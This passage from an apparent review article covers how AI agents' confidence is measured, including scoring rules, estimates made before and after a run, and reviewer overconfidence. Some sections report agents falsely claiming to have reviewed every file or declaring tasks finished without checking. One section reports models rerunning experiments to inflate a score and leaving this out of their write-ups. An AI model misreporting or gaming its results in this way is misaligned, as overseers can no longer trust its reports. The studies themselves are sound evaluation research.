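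The baseline works because failed runs last longer. About 20% of the agent's runs succeeded, but those runs contained only about 5% of the steps, so a late step almost always came from a failed run.

Holding the task fixed doesn't remove this confound. Over all steps, the step-counting baseline had a within-task AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.651 for the agent's confidence. Hathidara therefore also reports a depth-matched AUROC, which compares only estimates made at the same step of the same task. The agent's confidence scored 0.633 on that measure, on which step counting can only score 0.5. A simpler alternative is to take one estimate per run at a fixed step.

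### One number from many estimates

Computing run-level metrics from step-by-step estimates requires first reducing each run's estimates to one number. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) defines three ways to do this: take the last estimate, the average or the minimum. If an agent gives estimates of 0.9, then 0.6, then 0.8, the last is 0.8, the average is 0.77 and the minimum is 0.6.

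The choice changes the results. For a basic agent on ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues report:

| Rule | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 0.306 | 0.258 |
| Average | 0.286 | 0.272 |
| Minimum | 0.255 | 0.236 |

The minimum estimate does best on both metrics here, but this is weak evidence that it is the most informative. The minimum can never exceed the last estimate or the average, so it will tend to score better for any overconfident agent. It also tends to fall as runs get longer, so it partly reflects run length.

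The rule for combining step scores into one estimate can greatly change how well that estimate ranks successes above failures. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), one score computed from Qwen3.5-9B's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.725 on simulated telecom support tasks. Combining the same step scores differently gave 0.228, which means that failures usually ranked above successes. Anyone who tries several rules and reports the best one should choose it on separate runs from those used to evaluate it.

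If the agent was asked each time for the chance that the whole run would succeed, its last estimate is the natural choice because it uses the most information. If it was asked for the chance that each step was correct, none of the three rules gives the probability that the run will succeed, and multiplying the estimates is unreliable for the reasons given earlier.

### Scoring the whole sequence

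Reducing a run to one number also discards information that matters to anyone who acts on the estimates during the run. At step t, the correct estimate is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent continued many times from that point. Raghu and colleagues show that applying the Brier score to a summary of the run doesn't reward an agent for stating this value at every step.

Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at the first step and either 70% or 30% at the second. An agent that states these values averages 60% or 40%, which is 10 points from the final true chance. An agent that states 50% and then exaggerates to 90% or 10% averages 70% or 30%, and so gets a better expected Brier score. Under the minimum rule, an agent can open with 100% and then state the true chance, so that its first estimate doesn't lower the minimum if the chance rises. Under the last-estimate rule, honesty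 is optimal, but the earlier estimates can be anything because they don't affect the score.

Their alternative, the Trajectory Proper Score, scores each estimate against the final outcome and then takes a weighted sum:

TPS = Σ_t w_t · S(F_t, Y)

F_t is the estimate at step t, Y is the outcome, S is any strictly proper scoring rule and the weights w_t are positive. Because each term is best in expectation when F_t is the true chance at that step, only an agent that states the truth throughout gets the best expected total. The default weights emphasize early steps:

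w_t = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1))

For a run with T = 3 steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the agent estimates its chance of success at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 over the three steps and then fails, its weighted squared error is 0.81/2 + 0.36/3 + 0.64/6 ≈ 0.63. If it succeeds, the error is about 0.07.

The proof requires weights fixed in advance, but the default weights depend on the run's final length. This can undo the guarantee when failures last longer than successes. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed in 4 steps and half fail after 9. The first estimate has a weight of 0.4 in the successes and 0.2 in the failures, so the first estimate that scores best is 67%, even though the true chance of success is 50%. Raghu and colleagues limit the theorem to runs of the same length. Giving step t the same weight in every run that reaches it would avoid the problem.

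The trajectory score was tested on 201 runs of Gemma 4 31B on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where the model's stated confidence was nearly always around 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to other runs lowered AUROC by only 0.010, but it improved the trajectory score by 5.67 when S was the logarithmic score (ln F for a success and ln(1 − F) for a failure).

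The logarithmic score makes that difference look especially large. A failure rated at 0.95 receives a penalty of only 3.0, so most of the 5.67 must come from failures that the agent rated at almost exactly 1, because the penalty grows without limit as the rating approaches 1. The Brier score is bounded and easier to interpret. Comparing the estimates with the base rate is more informative here. After the adjustment, they scored just 0.008 better than a constant base-rate forecast, so they were no longer badly scaled but still carried almost no information.

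### How many runs are enough

Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so ten runs of one task give less information than one run each of ten tasks. Confidence intervals should account for this, usually through a bootstrap clustered by task, which draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each task drawn, recomputes the metric, and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

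Clustering can make an estimate of the base rate much less precise. In the collection with 17 models, differences between combinations of model and task accounted for about 70% of the variation in outcomes. With that much clustering, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks give an estimate about as precise as 137 independent runs would. At a base rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, instead of the 3 it would be if all 1,000 runs were independent.

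Chance differences between estimates and outcomes also inflate ECE in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives 50% to ten independent runs, the success rate in that bin will differ from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points. An ECE of 0.12 from bins that small may therefore be due to chance alone.

Within-task AUROC needs the most data because it can only use tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Hathidara evaluated the untrained ALFWorld agent on 128 tasks, but only 20 had both outcomes. The agent's within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606, with an interval from 0.515 to 0.696. Comparisons between the trained and untrained agents used only 7 to 13 tasks. With 142 tasks that had both outcomes, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but could have missed a true value of 0.53.

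## Asking an agent before it starts

An estimate made before a run can save the tokens that a failed run would use. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks that they lacked the tools to finish, and many carried on anyway. Depending on the model, a run that continued to failure used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as one that stopped early.

### What the agent may see and do

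Kaddour and colleagues limit the agent to reading the repository and its version history, because an agent that could try a fix and see test results might anchor on its own partial solution instead of judging the task. It would also do some of the work the estimate was meant to save.

Hidden reasoning can cause the same problem. If the task is to write one Python function, a reasoning model can write the whole function in its chain of thought and then report its confidence in a finished answer. Barkan and colleagues therefore used models without reasoning, or set the reasoning budget to zero, and asked for only a percentage. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) tells the model that starting to solve the problem counts as failing the task, and caps the reply at 256 tokens. That prompt also includes the problem's difficulty score, so the estimate may partly repeat a label that a new task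 would not have.

With reasoning switched off, the results describe models working in a way that few people would use for hard problems. Long agent tasks mostly avoid this problem, since a model can't repair a repository that it hasn't opened. Someone who only wants a good estimate can also let the model think first, as long as the thinking takes much less compute than the run.

### Overconfident, but usually better than chance

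In their first experiment, published in December 2025, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The prompt warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks separately.

Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most were better than chance at ranking tasks by their likelihood of success. The researchers ordered the models in each family by general capability, using average scores on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. However, the Claude models had more room to improve, since most had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

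Ranking was weak on longer tasks too. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the run had an AUROC of 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. The intervals for even the two higher figures reach down to about 0.5. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, but it succeeded 22% of the time. Asking several models doesn't solve this, because all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

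### Learning from failures in context

The second experiment by Barkan and colleagues tests whether models make better choices when they can see their earlier failures. The model plays a software contractor and is offered nine contracts, one at a time, each for one BigCodeBench task. In a single reply, it estimates its chance of success and accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code and learns whether it has gained or lost a dollar. The whole history stays in its context, and it is told to treat any accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence.

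The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model in the original line-up had solved and 193 that every one had failed. The researchers built one sequence for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, 2^9 = 512 in all, so half of the contracts at each position are solvable, whatever came before. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and received a slightly modified set. On average, a model makes nothing if it accepts every contract or declines every contract, and it earns 50 cents per contract if it chooses perfectly.

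This design leaves out the 676 tasks on which the models differed. A model can therefore do well by identifying tasks that are easy or hard for all the models, without any information about its own particular strengths.

The researchers tracked AUROC, the average estimate, the share of contracts accepted and the profit at each position in the sequence of nine contracts. GPT 4.1 barely changed its estimates or acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and cut its acceptance rate much more, to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also made much more money by the end, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%.

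AUROC improved only slightly for most models and didn't improve at all for Sonnet 3.5, so better ranking can't explain most of the extra profit. The expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

½ · (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance of success on 80% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and an 85% chance on all the rest. Its AUROC is 0.75. If it accepts contracts it rates above 50%, it accepts all of them and makes nothing. If it accepts only those it rates at 95%, it takes 55% of them and makes 25 cents per contract on offer, even though its ranking of the tasks is the same. Declining contracts at random would earn nothing, so models profited from greater caution only because their estimates already carried some information.

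In this experiment, a model never learns whether it would have succeeded at a contract it declined, so a model that became too cautious would get little evidence of its mistake. Chen and colleagues found a related problem when they searched for a harness that made an agent refuse impossible tasks, without also rewarding it for completing possible ones. On new retail tasks, the chosen harness produced no more correct refusals than the original (8 out of 32), and the agent solved only 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. These counts come from one run per task, but they show why a test of declining should include tasks that the agent ought to accept.

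### Reasonable choices from inflated estimates

A model can lose money because its estimates are too high or because its choices don't follow from them. Barkan and colleagues conclude that high estimates were the main problem, and that the models' choices were approximately rational given those estimates.

They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and found the cutoff that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. The researchers then used the cutoffs to work out how much the model appeared to value money. At the cutoff p, a rational agent with wealth w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility u satisfies

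p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

A cutoff of 80% makes sense only if losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Their instructions were to maximize profit, which calls for a cutoff of 50%, but also to decline any contract they weren't confident about. A high cutoff helps when estimates are inflated. It also explains how a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's estimates could make it accept far fewer contracts.

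The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks. The researchers point out that each model's utility always rises with wealth, as rationality requires, but the equation guarantees this for any cutoff strictly between 0 and 100%. The real evidence is that the models kept to their cutoffs. However, a model that accepts almost everything can do this easily, and putting the decision right after the number may encourage consistency. An agent well into a task may behave differently. In the blocked terminal tasks described earlier, GPT-5.5 often identified the obstacle but still failed to decline properly.

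### Estimates from the models of 2026

More recent models are still overconfident before they start. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three open models only the task descriptions from two sets of command-line tasks, and compared the models' success estimates with the results of 32 attempts per task. Each average estimate below is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

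| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Average estimate | Overconfidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 |

On TBLite, the models' success rates differ by 31 percentage points, but their average estimates differ by only 9. The estimates seem to have roughly reflected how hard the tasks were, but reflected little of how capable each model was. For one task, on authenticating a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

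GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score of the three models on TBLite, at 0.21. Taken at face value, its estimates were still slightly less accurate than a constant estimate of 73%, its base rate, which would have scored 0.20.

A test on much harder work produced a much larger gap. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. It then spent almost three weeks on them, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The model settled two of the conjectures while still compiling the list, another case of solving before estimating, and the researchers excluded them. They also removed problems that were misstated or that others had already solved.

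The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 conjectures, or 10.3%, with proofs checked by computer. That is a remarkable result for open conjectures, but the model's estimates averaged 61.7%, about 51 points too high. High estimates often rested on a plausible reduction of the problem that turned out not to be a full proof. The only conjecture rated at 90% came down to inequalities that the model couldn't prove.

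The AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70, so starting with the highest-rated ones would have been a better use of effort. But there were only nine successes, some of which shared a proof method, and a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC. A model that picks the problems it rates highest will tend to pick those it has overestimated, so the gap between predicted and actual success would probably be smaller on problems that someone else had chosen.

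### Predicting success without asking

The alternative is to predict success from past results and the task itself. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use item response theory, a method that test designers developed to compare exam candidates and questions. Each agent i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty β_j, and

P(agent i solves task j) = σ(θ_i − β_j)

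where σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is two units better has an 88% chance.

The researchers first fit abilities and difficulties to public benchmark results. They then train a linear model to predict difficulty from features of the task, such as a language model's ratings of how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy the result is to check. The linear model can therefore estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has tried. On held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predictions reached an AUROC of 0.841.

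That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found by asking agents. It pools many agents, so a predictor can score higher just by separating strong agents from weak ones. Predicting each agent's average success rate on every task gives an AUROC of 0.718, but the same method would give 0.5 with only one agent. The best features also include the reference solution and the tests, which nobody has before a real task. With the problem statement alone, the AUROC was 0.755 or 0.786, depending on the kind of features.

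A closer comparison is possible on SWE-bench Pro. The predictor scored 0.718 or 0.726 from the problem statement alone, against a baseline of 0.656, while Kaddour and colleagues' agents scored 0.53 to 0.64, against a baseline of 0.5. The gains over baseline aren't on the same scale and the agents differ, so these results aren't enough to conclude that the predictor ranks tasks better than the agents do.

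The predictor's clearer advantage is that it learns an agent's ability from results, not from the agent's own overconfident estimates. Ge and colleagues also split ability into separate parts for the model and the harness, and used these to predict results for new pairings of a known model with a known harness. On SWE-bench Verified, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 when using only each task's average success rate.

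### What the agent's own estimate adds

If a model had private knowledge of its abilities, it should predict its own successes better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether each of them would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Neither had a clear advantage in predicting itself. In the comparison they highlight, the accuracies were 77.6% for Llama's prediction of itself and 78.2% for Qwen's.

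This comparison is weak evidence because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done about as well as either model. But the same pattern appeared in other model families and without training. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen, which knew more, predicted both models' results better than Llama did.

A record of past results did help. Xiao and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B five similar questions, with another model's answers and whether they were right, before asking for its confidence in a new answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.862 when it judged Llama3.1-8B and from 0.725 to 0.796 when it judged Gemma3-27B. A smaller judge did slightly worse with the examples than without them. The contractors in Barkan and colleagues' experiment were given an arbitrary series of tasks and were told the results of only those they accepted,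 which may partly explain why their ranking barely improved.

These results come from question answering, and an agent's estimate may be more informative on a long task, particularly after it has read the repository. Anyone with a log of past runs can test this by fitting one predictor to task features and the agent's success record, fitting a second that also includes the agent's estimate, and comparing the two on new tasks. The estimate is most likely to improve predictions on unfamiliar tasks. Ge and colleagues trained their predictor on three benchmarks and applied it to a fourth, SWE-bench Pro, where its AUROC was at most 0.696.

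## Asking an agent after the run

After a run, an agent can be asked whether the patch it produced works, rather than whether it can do the task. If agents could answer this well, a team could merge the patches with high estimates and have a person review the rest. The most detailed test is by Kaddour and colleagues, with results from February 2026.

The study used 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, with changes averaging 107 lines across 4.1 files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task once. For each patch, a new agent running the same model received the task description and the patch, explored the patched repository and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. This reviewer had read-only access, so it couldn't see any test results.

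The table also covers estimates made before the run and a second kind of review, in which the agent is prompted to look for bugs. For those two, the average estimate is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

| Model (success rate) | When asked | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
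| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, find bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, find bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, find bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

### Confident about failures

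In the standard review after the run, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches a 73% chance of working on average, and 35% of them worked. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. Always estimating the model's actual success rate would give a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, and none of the nine scores in the table is better than that baseline.

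The agents mostly erred by overestimating their success. Across all models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 30%. Any judge that gives high estimates regardless of the outcome would produce the same asymmetry, and the estimates for successful and failed runs overlapped almost completely. The asymmetry is therefore not separate evidence that agents are especially bad at recognizing failure.

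In the standard review, 72% of the failed patches got an estimate of at least 70%. The three models produced 216 failed patches and 84 working ones in total, so a team that merged every patch rated 70% or higher would merge about 156 broken ones. About 65% of the merged patches would be broken even if all the working patches were merged too.

Overconfidence also appears in other agents and tasks. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, and its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across benchmarks and prompting methods.

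### Does seeing the patch help?

All three models had a lower AUROC after the run than before it. The reviewer should have ranked the outcomes at least as well, because it had the patch in addition to the task description and repository that the agent had before the run.

This is the study's most surprising result and one of its weakest statistically. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. No single difference is significant. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that AUROC changed in the same direction for all three models, but three independent changes would do so by chance a quarter of the time, and these aren't independent because they use the same 100 tasks.

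Their explanation is anchoring, in which a reviewer that sees a plausible patch may judge how sensible it looks and stop considering how hard the task is. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the run, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that it would need the exact name of a Chromium setting and had no outside reference to look it up in. The reviewer saw code that handled the different versions neatly, noted that the "logic seems sound" and gave an 82% chance of success to the patch, which failed.

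If seeing the patch generally reassured reviewers in this way, it should raise their average estimates. The averages rose by 3 or 4 points for GPT, but fell by 3 for Claude and by 22 for Gemini. So anchoring may well explain the qutebrowser case, but to explain the results in general, it would have to make estimates depend less on task difficulty without raising them overall.

The experiment had only one attempt per task, so it also can't show whether reading patches helps in choosing between two attempts at the same bug, which is where one would most expect it to help.

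Evidence from another setting points the other way. *Last Step Matters* compared agents' confidence at the final step with their average confidence over the first 70% of the run. Confidence rose by 15 points in runs that ended correctly and fell by 6 points in runs that didn't, and successes and failures diverged in this way in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Those agents were judging their own work with everything they had found still in context, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers judged the patch without that context. Estimates made after a run therefore aren't reliably better, but the evidence doesn't show that they are generally worse.

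### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

A standard reviewer tends to list what the patch does right. Under the alternative prompt, the reviewer must first look for problems, such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps, and only then give a probability. This prompt led the second Open Library reviewer to notice the missing output field and lower its estimate to 25%.

The search roughly doubled the average review's length and cost, from 12.7 steps and $0.23 to 23.4 steps and $0.52. But ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%.

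But when only a quarter or a third of patches work, anything that lowers all the estimates will improve calibration, even a prompt telling the reviewer to subtract 12 points. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the bug hunt had added information by comparing how far it lowered the estimates for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

| Model | Drop for working patches (points) | Drop for failed patches (points) | p-value of the difference |
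| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.09 |

GPT lowered its estimates by almost the same amount whether or not the patch worked, and its AUROC didn't improve. Platt scaling, which adjusts estimates with a formula fitted to past outcomes, brought the ECE of GPT's standard reviews down to 0.01 without a bug hunt. This ECE is less impressive than it sounds because the estimates, with an AUROC of 0.58, did little to distinguish working patches from failing ones, and the formula probably moved most of them close to 35%.

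For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed patches than on successful ones, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. We would expect this pattern if the models were really detecting bugs, but neither difference is statistically significant. Someone with a log of past outcomes should probably use it to correct the standard estimates first, then check on their own tasks whether spending the extra 29 cents per review improves the ranking.

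The bug hunt also made the models less likely to agree on a wrong prediction. All three made the same prediction for 44% of the tasks, down from 87% before the run, and 38% of these shared predictions were right, up from 13%.

### Combining two estimates

Kaddour and colleagues combined an agent's estimates from before and after the run by taking the average, the lower or the higher of the two. Taking the lower estimate reduced ECE relative to the standard review, from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but barely changed it for Gemini. The bug-finding prompt still had the lowest ECE for every model. They suggest that the more cautious estimate is usually correct, but with success rates this low, the lower of any two estimates will usually be closer to the truth.

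Taking the higher estimate had the opposite effect. For GPT and Claude, it produced the best AUROC of any method (0.68 and 0.65) and the worst overconfidence (44 and 46 points). It did not improve Gemini's ranking. There was no obvious reason for the higher estimate to rank better, and the best of several noisy AUROCs is probably partly due to luck, so the result needs testing on new tasks before anyone relies on it.

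### Judging one's own work

A small test with 25 tasks suggests that the reviewers' overconfidence doesn't come mainly from favouring their own model's code. The test swapped the patches between GPT and Gemini, and both reviewers rated GPT's patches higher. The GPT reviewer gave GPT's patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while the Gemini reviewer gave them 91% and 72%. GPT solved more of the 100 tasks than Gemini did, so both reviewers may have noticed better work. All four averages, including those for the other model's patches, were far above either model's success rate on the full set.

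A much larger experiment did find that some models judge their own code more leniently. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review finished code from 140 Python projects. Each model accepted or rejected a set of 2,180 implementations written by the ten models, without knowing which model had written each one. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of the wrong ones by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

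The GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14% to 34%) than of other models' correct code (45% to 61%). So they were more likely to approve their own work, but not better at judging it. One explanation that fits both findings is that a reviewer compares the code with what it would have written, and so approves code that shares its reading of the request, even when that reading is wrong. If so, a reviewer from a different model family would catch some errors that the model that wrote the code can't, but would also reject more good work.

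### Reviewers that can run tests

Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code, not execute it. Cuadron and Gupta let their reviewers write and run tests, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool time per review, but this made little difference. Across all ten models, the verdicts were right 53% of the time.

Half of the implementations were wrong. Each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, so recognising a hard request didn't help the reviewer. The experiment is therefore a within-task test, which Kaddour and colleagues' design couldn't provide.

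| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

A pair counts as told apart if the reviewer rejects the wrong version and accepts the correct one. The reviewers in the table differ greatly in strictness and very little in discernment. GPT-6 Astra catches far more wrong code than Claude Fable 5 does, but it rejects correct code at almost the same rate as wrong code. Youden's J separates the two qualities:

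J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1

A reviewer that ignores the code has a J of 0, however strict it is, and a perfect reviewer has a J of 1. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest J, at 0.15, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.01. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC equals (1 + J)/2, so these scores correspond to AUROCs of about 0.58 and 0.51.

The reviewers' tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews. Opus 5.5 did best at telling the two versions apart, but it wrote tests that the wrong version failed and the correct version passed for only 12.8% of the pairs. A reviewer bases its tests on its own understanding of the request, so the tests will also miss whatever it has overlooked.

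These were difficult cases. An agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished, so the easiest bugs to find were probably gone. Models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and no human has reviewed the requests yet, so some "wrong" code may be a fair reading of an unclear request. A verdict also carries less information than a probability, so GPT-6 Astra might rank code better than its verdicts suggest if it gave probabilities instead.

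A reviewer can fail to spot errors and still have a small average gap between its confidence and the success rate. The same ten models completed about 95% of the requests when they took them one at a time. A reviewer that approved all of that work with complete certainty would find none of the failures, but it would be overconfident by only about 5 points, compared with the 34 to 55 points that Kaddour and colleagues measured on harder tasks. Those failures do more harm when later work builds on them. In chains of 20 requests, where each request starts from the code left by the previous one, the models completed only 51% of the chains on average.

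Agents' reports can be very accurate when the task comes with a good check. *AutoformBench (2026)* asked agents to write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In the 2,969 runs that ended with a report of "solved" or "unsolved", the report matched the grader 2,959 times, and all ten mismatches were false claims of success. GPT-6 Astra, which could barely tell right code from wrong in the review experiment, was correct in 339 of 341 runs. This is probably because Lean rejects broken proofs, so an agent that runs it learns most of what the grader will find. Accurate reports here seem to depend more on what the agent can check than on how well it judges.

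### What agents report when nobody asks for a number

Most users never ask for a probability and instead read the agent's final message, which is a poor substitute. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. The agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, which made 80.4% of them misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened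 every file. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour, so the rates won't carry over to ordinary work.

Browser agents have an action for declaring a task finished, and it is just as uninformative about whether the task succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions (2026)* tested agents on deliberately altered tasks. Four of the six text-based agents ended 99% to 100% of their runs with this action, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 used the action in about 65% of runs, but more than half of those runs had also failed. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message from the network and stopped without checking the order's status.

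Asking an agent for a numerical confidence rating doesn't help if the rating rests on the same weak evidence as its claim of success. *Confidence Comes from Experience (2026)* gives the example of an agent that ordered groceries and added the delivery to a calendar. The agent stated 90% confidence because every call to the shop and the calendar had returned "success". But it hadn't specified a delivery slot, so the date had defaulted to the current day.

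No published study seems to have repeated Kaddour and colleagues' measurement of agents' after-the-run probabilities on the strongest models of autumn 2026. *Done Is Not Correct (2026)* examines how well agents verify their own computer-aided designs, but the models it tests, which include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Max, are not the latest. AI companies do track false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours. Such scores count false statements rather than comparing an agent's probabilities with its results.

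An agent can overstate its success even when it knows better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each. The target was to match the improvement from a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both had rerun nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the result, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating experiments "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left the repeats out, and Fable 5's gave them only a brief mention. Better calibration wouldn't have corrected either write-up, because both models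 already knew that the reruns would inflate their results.

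## Tracking confidence and noticing errors during a run

An estimate of success made during a run should fall when the agent makes an error and rise again if the agent fixes it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) marks the errors in 1,259 recorded runs by agents that used websites and desktop applications. In runs with errors, the agent completed the task 60% of the time if it fixed all of them, 21% if it fixed none and 18% if it fixed only some. Right after an error, a good estimate for these agents would lie between 20% and 60%, since the agent may still fix it. The estimate would then move towards one end of that range as it became clear whether the agent had fixed the error.

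Single estimates should move, but their average over many runs should not. If p_t is a calibrated estimate at turn t, then

E[p_(t+1) | everything known at turn t] = p_t

because an agent that expects to be more confident at the next turn already has reason to be more confident now. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs, and half of its runs contain a serious mistake by turn ten. If 20% of those runs succeed and 60% of the others do, the estimates should start at 40% and then split into 20% and 60%, which still average 40%. If the average starts above the base rate, a fall corrects an early mistake and a rise makes it worse.

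### Confidence rose in one study and fell in another

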